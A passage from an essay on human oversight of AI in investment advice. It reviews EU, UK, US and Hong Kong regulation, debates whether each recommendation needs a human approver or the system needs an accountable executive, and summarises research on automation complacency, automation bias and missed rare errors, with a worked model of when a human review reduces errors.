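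Older AI guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in the UK, is unusual in addressing the penalty for disagreeing with an AI system. It tells organisations to give staff the authority, incentives and support to override the system's decisions where necessary. An adviser doesn't have that incentive if writing up a refusal takes as long as handling seven other cases.

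### Whether the EU AI Act covers investment advice

The EU AI Act describes human oversight in more detail than any of these texts. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

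But investment advice generally isn't high-risk under the Act. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, has two entries that specifically concern finance. One covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores, except when it is used to detect fraud. The other covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The list doesn't include robo-advice, portfolio management or trading. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a product such as a medical device or a machine, but that rule doesn't cover investment either.

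Some investment firms will still have high-risk systems. If a broker uses AI to decide how much a client may borrow against her shares, the AI is probably evaluating her creditworthiness, which is a high-risk use. If a client holds funds inside a life insurance policy, the high-risk list covers AI that prices her insurance but not AI that picks the funds. The European Commission can add uses within the areas the list already covers.

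The Act's duties for listed uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2027. On that timetable, even a bank scoring loan applicants has another year before Article 14 binds it, and a typical robo-adviser has no date by which it must comply.

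The Act is still worth studying because it tries to legislate against reviewers deferring to machines. Article 14 says overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to give an automated output more weight than it deserves. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier provision of EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. They doubt Article 14 will achieve much, partly because it puts the duty on the wrong party. The provider must enable awareness but controls only the design, and research attributes the bias to motivation and organisation as well.

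In the 120-case shift, the software company could put a warning about automation bias on every screen, and the adviser could believe it completely, but she would still have only two minutes per case because her employer set the workload. Article 26 doesn't mention time, but it might help, since an employer that allows so little time is arguably not giving her the necessary support.

Enforcement would also be difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that proving a reviewer deferred too much often requires knowing what an unbiased decision would have been, which may be impossible to establish. This is especially hard in investment, because profit or loss doesn't reliably show whether a recommendation was sound. Laux and Ruschemeier also note that the Act's high-risk classification doesn't take into account a system's tendency to induce automation bias. An app that pushed users to accept every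 suggestion wouldn't fall under Article 14 for that reason alone.

### What financial regulators expect

The AI Act has little bearing on investment services, so the main European text on AI in this area is ESMA's *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), a public statement on how MiFID II applies. Its central point is that a firm's management body remains responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. MiFID II's detailed rules already provide that using an automated system doesn't reduce a firm's responsibility for assessing suitability, which is the duty to recommend only what suits the client.

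ESMA's statement lists over-reliance as a risk for both firms and clients. ESMA expects management to understand how the firm uses AI, and staff, particularly those in control functions, to be trained in the tools' risks as well as their operation. Firms should check the accuracy of the information going into a system and check its output "sufficiently" often. They should also test systems under extreme market conditions and record the data, algorithms and later changes. ESMA wants more testing where AI has more influence on clients. It also expects firms to control employees' use of public chatbots that management hasn't approved.

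ESMA's statement does not require a person to approve each recommendation. A robo-adviser could send out 10,000 recommendations without a human reading any of them and still meet ESMA's expectations through testing, monitoring and records. An advice firm that never tests its software would not meet them, even if its staff approved every case.

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission, which regulates investment firms there, issued a circular on generative AI language models in November 2024. The commission treats using these models to give clients investment recommendations, advice or research as high-risk. It expects firms to have a human review the output for factual accuracy before it goes to the user. It also asks firms to test and monitor the models, and keeps senior management responsible.

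A recommendation can be factually accurate and still unsuitable. A language model could describe a fund's costs, holdings and past returns perfectly and still recommend it to someone who needs her money next year. A reviewer who checked only the facts would approve it. Checking the facts also takes time. The reviewer has to read a fund's full document to confirm a one-page summary, and she can't do that if she has two minutes per case.

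In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees brokers under the SEC, mostly leaves the choice to firms. In a 2024 notice, it reminded them that its existing rules, including the duty to supervise, apply to AI as they do to other technology. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA added a discussion of AI agents. The report lists agents acting without human validation and approval as a risk, and suggests that firms consider where to have a human in the loop. This is sensible, but offers little help to a firm that already has an approver and wants to know whether 120 cases are too many.

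The FCA has also avoided special rules for AI. Jessica Rusu, who is in charge of data at the regulator, told a parliamentary committee that it did not intend to "introduce prescriptive AI rules", according to BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025). The FCA repeated this position in June 2026, according to Buzzacott's *AI in asset management*. It relies instead on the existing Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes named executives accountable for particular parts of a firm. The Mills review leaves both in place, and A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* predicts some clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI.

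Firms have found it hard to work out what such general duties mean for new uses of AI. To help them, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision, its contact with industry and its schemes for testing AI. The examples fall into three areas, which are the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (LawFuel, *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI*, 2026). So the FCA approaches human review through a firm's wider duties. It also warns of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026). This differs from an adviser's deference to her software, though it leaves her with less to check the software's output against.

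Lawyers disagree about how clear the FCA's expectations have become. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, sees the regulator moving from theory to "tangible operational expectations". Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argues that the October findings do little to clarify what the FCA expects. This uncertainty could become expensive, as Law360 UK's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warnings that the FCA may take action over failings it has detected at more than 200 firms, though this is their prediction and not an FCA announcement.

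The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. When a firm uses agents, the business and its senior managers remain responsible for its regulatory obligations, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

The table compares the texts that deal specifically with human involvement or AI.

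| Text | Does it apply to investment advice? | What it asks of human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on GDPR Article 22 | If the system evaluates the client and affects her significantly | A reviewer with authority, competence and all the relevant data, if the firm wants to avoid Article 22 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Under similar conditions | "Meaningful" involvement, if the firm wants to avoid the safeguards |
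| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Generally not | Competent people who can override and stop the system |
| ESMA's 2024 statement | Yes | Management responsibility, training, testing and records |
| Hong Kong's 2024 circular | Yes, if a language model produces it | A factual check before the output goes out |
| FINRA's oversight report for 2026 | Yes, for brokers | Firms consider where to put a human in the loop |

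None of them sets a minimum time for a review. A regulator would struggle to choose one, since a reviewer may need less than 20 seconds to check a trade that restores a 60/40 split but more than 20 minutes for a pension transfer. But without any requirement on workload, a firm can meet every explicit condition about the reviewer's skills and powers and still leave her too little time to use them.

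### Approving each case or answering for the system

The difference between Hong Kong and ESMA reflects a disagreement about what oversight is for. One aim is to stop an individual bad recommendation before it reaches the client. Another is to make sure somebody is accountable for the whole system and has reason to keep it working properly. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May 2026, officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important than having a human in the loop.

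The 120-case shift is one reason to agree with them. As volumes grow, a firm must either hire far more reviewers or shorten each review until it catches nothing. Laux and Ruschemeier quote an opinion from before the AI Act in which the European Parliament said that a human in the loop isn't a feasible corrective in all cases, although it still called for meaningful oversight of high-risk systems.

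An accountable executive can also have the software changed or stop using it, which an approver can't. If the software treats blank answers about debts as "no debts", the approver can correct the cases she notices, but the executive can have the error fixed for everyone. The executive's responsibility also doesn't shrink as the system becomes more autonomous. This will matter more if Freshfields (2026), another law firm, is right that the Mills review prepares for a market in which clients and firms mainly delegate to AI rather than use it for assistance. Even then, the review keeps firms responsible for customer outcomes, as Grant Thornton's *Embedding Consumer Duty in an AI governance framework* points out.

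However, accountability mostly works after the harm, and only if someone notices it. The pension client whose adviser relied on the 6% forecast has a portfolio that looks normal, so she has no reason to complain. Without a complaint or a visible loss, a regulator may never question the executive. But an approver can challenge the forecast before the trade, if she has the time and knowledge.

Some harm is also hard to undo. A defined-benefit pension pays a guaranteed income for life, and someone who transfers out of one usually can't get back in. In Britain, people must take regulated advice before giving up such a pension if it is worth more than £30,000. A person who says no before the transfer protects the client better than compensation ten years later from a firm that may no longer exist.

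Case-by-case approval can also catch rare problems. A system that gives good recommendations to 98% of clients may do very well in a firm's tests, and the other 2% may be people whose lives don't fit the questionnaire. Someone who knows a client is well placed to see that she is one of them. This argument is much weaker when the approver has never met the client and reads the same data as the software.

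Requiring approval has some value even when reviewers are careless, because it slows trading down. If a faulty update makes the software recommend the wrong fund to 10,000 clients, an agent acting without approval could place all the orders in a morning. Advisers approving 120 orders per shift would need more than 80 shifts, which would give the firm time to discover the fault. But paying advisers to create this delay is expensive, and automatic limits on trading could do it for less.

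The officials are probably right about the order of priority, provided firms don't take it as permission to drop approval everywhere. An accountable executive can decide which cases need human approval, and should require it where a mistake would be large or irreversible and a reviewer could realistically spot it. The FCA has seen a similar approach in firms' use of advanced AI for cyber security, where safeguards include human approval for higher-risk actions and limits on what a model may do (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). In investment, a well-informed adviser would review the pension transfer, while software with tight limits would handle the routine 60/40 rebalancing.

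### Who takes the blame

Even when senior people are accountable, blame can fall on someone below them. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how responsibility for an accident can fall on a person who had little control over the automated system involved. She named the idea after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that here the nearest human absorbs the blame and the technology is protected.

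One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control-room light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it, so the operators thought the valve was shut. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly a plane that automation normally handled, and their speed readings were unreliable. In both cases, public accounts put much of the blame on the operators' mistakes and gave less attention to the systems that had made those mistakes likely.

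Suppose the adviser approves the fund whose summary left out the suspension clause, and the fund later suspends withdrawals. The client's file has her name next to "reviewed and approved". Unless the firm keeps unusually good records, the file won't show that she had 119 other cases that day or that the summary omitted the clause. She looks negligent, although her employer chose the software, the summary and the workload.

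Elish's argument rests on a few famous accidents and the reaction to them, so it shows how blame can shift but not how often it does. Financial regulation also counters this shift, since ESMA and the FCA both hold the firm and its management responsible. The client can usually seek compensation from the firm without proving which employee was at fault.

Yet the British rules could still allow a crumple zone inside the firm, with an adviser taking the blame for a check that could not have worked. The FCA can act against a senior manager when the firm breaks a rule in her area, but only if she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A human check is an obvious step for her to cite. The FCA's conduct rules also require most financial staff to act with due skill, care and diligence, and an adviser who approved a recommendation without reading the fund document may have broken them. The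 same check would then support the manager's defence and count against the adviser. To avoid this, a regulator would have to ask whether the check could have worked, and treat an impossible workload as the manager's failure.

The client can end up in the same position. If a firm asks her to approve each trade its AI proposes, it can later say that she agreed to them all. She will often be less competent and less informed than the adviser, and she may be approving trades on her phone. Jamie Dimon's view that customers must take responsibility for the agents they let into their accounts is much easier to defend when they chose the agent themselves and could refuse a trade based on information they understood than when their only control was a click.

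In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that people are often unable to perform the oversight expected of them, and that the policies can make faulty algorithms seem acceptable. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before they adopt it. The case for such a strict rule is weaker in investment than in government, where people often can't choose another provider. But an advice firm could fairly easily test its own oversight. Before telling clients that an adviser checks every recommendation, it could measure how many bad ones the adviser catches in a two-minute review.

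## Automation complacency and automation bias

An adviser who approves a bad recommendation from software may have checked the software less than its reliability and the stakes warrant, which is automation complacency. Or she may have looked at the evidence against the recommendation and still given the software's output more weight than it deserved, which is automation bias. Counting the bad recommendations she approves wouldn't show why she approved them.

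Suppose the software recommends a portfolio for a client it lists as having no debts, but the notes from the client's last meeting mention a £60,000 loan. The adviser knows the software sometimes gets debts wrong, and a mistake would be costly. If she doesn't open the notes, she is being complacent. If she reads about the loan but assumes, without any reason, that the software must have newer information, she is showing automation bias. The two often occur together, since an adviser who gives the software too much weight will see little point in opening the notes.

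Researchers don't always separate automation complacency from automation bias. In *Automation*, her final report on a research project for NASA, Skitka uses "automation bias" for both failing to look and wrongly deferring. The EU AI Act defines automation bias as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, a definition Laux and Ruschemeier consider legally expedient but scientifically simplified. Taken literally, the Act's wording would count someone as biased for relying out of habit on a trustworthy system.

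A complacent adviser isn't necessarily lazy, because she may be working hard on something else, such as the 119 other cases in her shift. Complacency also differs from justified trust. If software restores a 60/40 split correctly 9,999 times in 10,000 and anyone can reverse a mistake the next day, an adviser who checks a few cases a month may be checking enough. Whether she is complacent depends on how much checking the situation calls for, so the outcome of a single case can't settle the question. She may skip a necessary check without consequence, or make a sensible number of checks and still miss an error.

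### Errors of omission and commission

An error of omission means missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. Suppose a firm lets clients hold at most 5% of their portfolio in one company. A client with £400,000 owns £18,000 of a company's shares directly and another £14,000 through a fund. Her true holding is 8%, but the monitoring software counts only the direct shares, which make up 4.5%, and gives no warning. The portfolio manager therefore doesn't look inside the fund and misses the breach.

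An error of commission means acting on an automated output that is wrong. For example, the software might confuse two bond funds with similar names and recommend selling the client's fund because the other has suspended withdrawals. The manager has the latest report on the client's fund, which shows that withdrawals are running normally, but she follows the recommendation and sells.

These categories come from research on cockpit systems, where an alarm either sounds or doesn't. They fit language models less neatly. An adviser who buys a fund after reading an AI summary that left out the suspension clause has both missed a problem the system didn't flag and acted on a misleading output. It makes sense to call this an omission, because nothing in the summary was false and she would have had to look for the clause herself.

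### Two flight-simulator experiments

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked volunteers in a simplified flight simulator to keep a marker on a target and manage fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. At the same time, the volunteers had to catch the faults that the automation missed. For some, the automation corrected a constant share of the faults, either about 88% or about 56%. For others, the share switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

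People using automation with variable reliability caught 82% of its failures, while people using automation with constant reliability caught 33%. Average reliability was the same for both groups, so the gap came from constancy. It appeared after about 20 minutes. The usual explanation is that people whose system behaved consistently learned to trust it and turned their attention elsewhere, while the others kept having to revise their expectations.

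Divided attention also mattered. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the reliability of the automation made no difference. An adviser who only has to check one recommendation is much better placed to catch an error than one who checks it between phone calls. The 20-minute figure is specific to this simulator and doesn't indicate how many weeks of good recommendations it takes before an adviser stops opening the notes.

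The second experiment compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) published the result in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, and Skitka's NASA report gives the details. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a point on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

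The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that it could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always right.

| Average result | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid didn't announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
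| Correct responses overall, of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although they could have caught each one by glancing at the gauges or the map. Over all 100 events, the students with the aid still did better. The published abstract's claim that people without the aid outperformed the others is true only of the events where the aid failed. Judging by the totals, the students without the aid got full marks for the six wrong-instruction events, since they had no instruction to follow, so the scoring didn't inflate the aid's advantage.

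A firm therefore can't judge an AI tool only by the errors its reviewers miss. But the total gives every event equal weight, and in investment, eleven small improvements may not make up for one unsuitable pension transfer.

The students deferred to the aid even though they underrated it. On average they thought that it announced 81% of events and gave the right instruction 82% of the time, when both figures were 94%. Misplaced confidence in the aid therefore doesn't explain these results well. The results don't suggest laziness either, because both groups reported the same effort and tracked the target equally well.

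People who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task tended to make more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Only 39 people answered these questions, and they did so after the flights, so some may have been trying to explain their own behaviour to themselves. Still, a firm could encourage this feeling, for example by describing its software to advisers as a "suitability check".

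The experiment couldn't show whether the students who followed wrong instructions had skipped the gauges or had seen and discounted them, because they pressed the same button in either case. Skitka raises both possibilities. Skipping the gauges would be complacency in the sense used here, and discounting them would be bias. A firm that wants to prevent such errors needs to know which occurred, since making the meeting notes easier to open won't help an adviser who reads them and still follows the software.

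### Why people miss rare errors

As software improves, its mistakes become rarer, and people are bad at finding rare things even without a machine to defer to. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images, somewhat like airport baggage scans, for particular objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues thought that people who keep correctly answering "nothing there" start to end each search sooner, until they are giving up before they would normally have found the target.

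Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), suspected that people who missed a target often noticed it just after answering. Twenty young adults each searched 1,400 images for tools, and half of them could press a key to change their previous answer. Those without the key missed 10% of the tools when half the images contained one and 31% when only 2% did. Those with it missed 4% and 10%, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the misses were therefore mistaken key presses by people answering in under three seconds.

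If all rare errors were like this, an "undo" button would solve much of the problem for reviewers. It would help an adviser who clicks "approve" because she has fallen into a rhythm, then notices the wrong amount as the screen disappears. But an adviser can't correct a mistake she never saw, and spending two minutes on each case is slower work than this. Fleck and Mitroff made a similar point about radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and cited a 2003 radiology study that found no significant effect of rarity.

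Later research has been less reassuring about professionals. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence that trained radiologists and American airport screeners are also more likely to miss targets when targets are rare, and that drivers are more likely to miss road hazards when hazards are rare. Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the task, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms.

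Cox (*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, 2026) explains that when targets are rare, both correct detections and false alarms usually fall, which suggests that people demand stronger evidence before reporting a target, as well as giving up sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026) studied 60 members of the public searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of images, and attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. An adviser might likewise stop reading early, dismiss an odd figure because odd figures have always turned out to be fine, or let her attention drift.

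Whether a reviewer catches an error depends on how rare that kind of error is, as well as how rare errors are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who regularly finds wrong account numbers may look alert but still miss the one fund in a thousand with an unusual withdrawal clause.

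In these searches, unlike in the flight experiments, the target stays in view. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that older vigilance research used signals that soon disappeared, while a radiologist can look at an image for as long as she chooses. An adviser can likewise keep studying a recommendation, but a trader watching an algorithm's orders is in a situation closer to that of the older experiments.

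The rare-target studies used no automated aid, so they aren't evidence of automation complacency. But they do make complacency harder to diagnose in an investment firm. If an adviser misses the only bad recommendation in a month, she may have been deferring to the software, or she may have missed it because such errors are rare, as she would have missed a colleague's rare mistake.

### How often a good monitor would look

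Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a more basic objection in *Attention and complacency* (2000). Someone with several tasks can't watch everything all the time, so she has to sample, and even optimal sampling will miss things that happen between looks. A missed failure therefore proves complacency only if she looked less often than an optimal monitor would have.

The flight experiment shows how this could happen. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds in the red zone, so a student who looked at the gauges every 15 seconds would catch about two-thirds of these events. If the joystick task was demanding enough to make 15 seconds the right interval, a student doing both jobs well would still miss the other third.

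A simple calculation shows why a good monitor should look less often as a system improves. Suppose a trader supervises an algorithm that is selling shares. Each look costs *c* in attention taken from her other work, faults occur at a rate of *λ* per minute, and a fault costs *k* for every minute until she notices it. If she looks every *T* minutes, she notices a fault after *T*/2 minutes on average, so her expected cost per minute is

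*c*/*T* + *λkT*/2

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/*λk*).

Suppose each check of an automated system costs £1, faults occur once every 1,000 minutes on average, and each fault costs £500 a minute until it is noticed. The person monitoring the system should then check it every two minutes. If an upgrade makes faults four times rarer, she should check every four minutes. The average fault will then last two minutes instead of one and cost £1,000 instead of £500. Her manager, seeing only that the latest fault went unnoticed for twice as long, might well call her complacent, although she has adjusted correctly and the total cost of faults has halved.

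Economists have made a related argument about whole markets. Mackowiak and Wiederholt (2011), in *Inattention to Rare Events*, asked why people were so unprepared for the global financial crisis. In their model, people can process only a limited amount of information when they plan for different situations. They end up unprepared for a situation if it is unlikely, the best response to it is unrelated to what works in normal times, and each person gains from doing what others do. This inattention is sensible for each person but may leave everyone badly exposed.

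The comparison with students who had no aid only partly answers Moray and Inagaki's objection. It shows that people could catch nearly all of the six events while doing the other tasks. But students with the aid had a reason to look less often, because it announced 94% of events. Skitka's account doesn't specify any penalty for missing a gauge or letting the target drift, so we can't calculate how often they should have looked. The objection is weaker for the wrong instructions, which specified when and where to look.

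Bagheri and Jamieson tried to calculate the optimum directly in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. Their model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. That differs from the trader's case, probably because a gauge event in such a simulation lasts only a few seconds. Catching events that short requires checking at least every few seconds, however rare they are.

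According to the model, people in the earlier data who had constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they should have, but they became more efficient over time. If growing trust had been making them complacent, their monitoring should have got worse, so this result is evidence against complacency as the explanation for their poor detection. It doesn't rule complacency out, because someone could start out checking far too little and improve without ever checking enough.

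To meet the objection, a study of advisers or traders would need four kinds of data:

- When the person looked at evidence independent of the AI, taken from eye tracking or computer logs.
- How often the AI made errors, how long each one remained catchable, and what the person knew about this.
- What it cost to look, to miss an error and to reject a good output.
- What other work she had, and what it would cost to neglect it.

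Before seeing how an adviser performed, researchers could calculate how often she should have checked the AI's work. If she checked less often than that, she was complacent. If she checked often enough and still let an error through, she was unlucky, failed to recognise the error, or saw it but gave the AI too much weight. Most advice firms could collect some data on checking fairly easily, since their systems can log whether an adviser opened the meeting notes. But an adviser can open a document without reading it, and few firms know how often their software is wrong.

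### Training and experience

Skitka's second study tested obvious remedies on 144 students. Half the crews had one member and half had two. The researchers told one group that they could check the aid's instructions and a second group that they must. They taught a third group about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

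Training that explained the errors reduced only errors of commission. Students who had this training followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 in the first group. Neither ordering people to verify nor the prompt made a significant difference, and none of the measures reduced errors of omission. This difference makes sense, because someone who remembers her training can question an instruction when it arrives, but she has nothing to question when an announcement is missing.

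Adding a second person didn't help either. However, the co-pilots also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, so this tested the effect of adding a busy colleague rather than a dedicated checker. In an advice firm, the second person to sign a recommendation is probably a busy colleague too.

In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts as well as beginners. Skitka's result suggests that the conclusion about training is slightly too strong for errors of commission. But even her best-trained group followed 43% of the wrong instructions in a test taken straight after the training. A firm that relied on an annual course would be assuming a larger and much longer-lasting effect than her study showed.

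Evidence is mixed on whether experience protects people from these errors. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues (1998) found that professional pilots made both kinds of error in a simulator, and that more experienced pilots were worse at noticing the automation's failures. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at all experience levels classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 46%, so experience gave substantial but incomplete protection.

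These results are consistent if experience mainly improves a person's judgement of evidence she has looked at. A radiologist is looking at the image, so she can see when a suggestion doesn't match it. A pilot who isn't watching a gauge doesn't benefit from knowing how to read it, and she may have learned from years of reliable automation that she needn't watch.

Using AI may also erode expertise. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after they began working with it. A single clinical study doesn't establish that the same will happen to investment analysts. If it does, the experienced people a firm keeps as a safeguard will become less effective in that role the more they use AI.

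### Newer evidence, and how far it applies to finance

The classic experiments used simple automation, but Bengio and colleagues conclude that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that evidence for it in tasks using generative AI has accumulated since their previous report in January 2025. They also say that the size and persistence of the bias seem to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

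In the largest experiment they describe, 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The extra effort was part of the experiment's design, so the first result is fairly direct evidence that people disagree less when disagreeing is harder. The same would apply to an adviser who has to justify every refusal in writing.

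Bengio and colleagues also report a study of people who wrote with a chatbot's help. Both the opinions in the text and the writers' own opinions moved towards those the chatbot suggested. Asking an AI to draft the case for a share could likewise change an analyst's own view of it, so that she would no longer be an independent check on the draft when she reviewed it.

But the results depend heavily on who takes part in these studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews experiments on AI systems that give reasons for their outputs. It counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of those nine recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short online tasks, and asked them to judge things like whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with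 relevant expertise but gave them tasks they wouldn't do in their jobs. Three tested experts on their own kind of work and found much weaker evidence of bias. (These groups add up to ten, not nine, so the counts are approximate.) All four studies that found no bias used experts doing their own kind of work.

Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in earlier studies came from participants who had no incentive to review the AI properly. This is plausible, since someone paid per task loses money by thinking carefully. But the experts and online workers differed in knowledge and familiarity with the task as well as motivation, and the review can't separate the effects of these differences. Most of the studies that found bias also involved predictions, which are harder to check. In the mammography experiment, experts deferred heavily even when doing roughly their own work, though no patient's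 treatment depended on their answers.

This is a reason not to apply the laboratory percentages directly to finance. Skitka's students followed 65% of bad recommendations, but we can't infer that portfolio managers would do the same. Portfolio managers know more about their subject, and their careers and their clients' money depend on their decisions. Studies of bankers and other finance professionals are needed to measure how much this protects them.

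Other features of investing have the opposite effect. Ziadeh and Knoche found that people rely on AI most when they have to predict something from incomplete data, which describes most investment decisions. Reliance also rises when there are more variables or no clear answer. If a system predicts a number, such as a share price, someone who disagrees has to come up with her own number or range.

The students in the flight experiments also had gauges that were always right, whereas an investor has no equally reliable way to check a forecast. The experiments therefore apply most directly to errors about facts the investor can check in the file, such as a debt, a fee or a withdrawal clause.

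Experts also may not work carefully when they have little incentive to. An adviser reviewing a pension transfer for a client she has known for ten years resembles the experts in Ziadeh and Knoche's review, who were doing their own work and cared about the result. If she has to clear 120 approvals in four hours for people she has never met, her incentives are much closer to those of the online workers.

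## When relying on AI is justified and when it is not

Complacency can lead an adviser to accept an AI tool's wrong outputs, which is over-reliance. An adviser who checks everything can also harm her clients if she keeps overruling good recommendations, which is under-reliance. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on the subject and distinguishes reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. An adviser can distrust her firm's software and still follow it because she has no time to do anything else.

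Researchers usually measure appropriate reliance by asking participants for their own answer, showing them the AI's answer and letting them revise theirs. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes four possible results when the two initial answers differ.

| | The AI is right and she was wrong | The AI is wrong and she was right |
|---|---|---|
| She switches to the AI's answer | Correct reliance on the AI | Over-reliance |
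| She keeps her own answer | Under-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

This scheme leaves out cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake. If an adviser and her software both forecast that shares will return 6% a year when the forecast should have been 8%, she will be wrong whether she relies on the software or on her own judgment. Such cases are probably common in investment, where analysts and models use much of the same data.

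"Right" here means suitable for the client given the information available at the time, whatever the investment later earns. Even so, an adviser may be unable to meet the definition. Suppose 5% of the recommendations are bad and nothing she could read would distinguish them from the rest. Her best option is to accept them all, yet a researcher would count each bad one as over-reliance. Whether her reliance is justified therefore depends on how well she can tell good recommendations from bad ones, and on how many are bad.

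### When a review reduces errors

Let *e* be the share of outputs that the AI gets wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *h* of the wrong outputs, but she also wrongly overturns a share *f* of the right ones. Her review removes *e*·*h* errors per output and adds (1 − *e*)·*f* new ones, so it reduces errors only if

*e*·*h* > (1 − *e*)·*f*

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 AI recommendations, correcting 40% of the wrong ones and overturning 3% of the right ones. If the AI's error rate is 5%, she corrects 20 of its 50 errors but overturns an average of 28.5 of the 950 good recommendations, so the total rises from 50 errors to 58.5. If the AI's error rate is 20%, she corrects 80 errors and adds an average of 24, so the total falls from 200 to 144.

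| AI's error rate | Errors before review | Corrected | Added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 29.7 | 35.7 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| 7% | 70 | 28 | 27.9 | 69.9 |
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 24 | 144 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. Her review does harm when the software's error rate is low because there are so many good recommendations she could wrongly overturn. Her review neither helps nor harms at an error rate of about 7%, so an upgrade that cut the software's errors from 20% to 5% would make a useful review harmful. To help at 5%, she would have to overturn fewer than 2.1% of the good recommendations while still correcting 40% of the bad ones.

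The same numbers give the chance that she is right when she overrules the software. At an error rate of 20%, 80 of her 104 overrides are right (77%), but at 5%, only 20 of 48.5 are (41%). A doubt strong enough to justify overruling mediocre software may therefore be too weak to justify overruling good software, and she can't tell which situation she is in unless she knows roughly how often the software is wrong.

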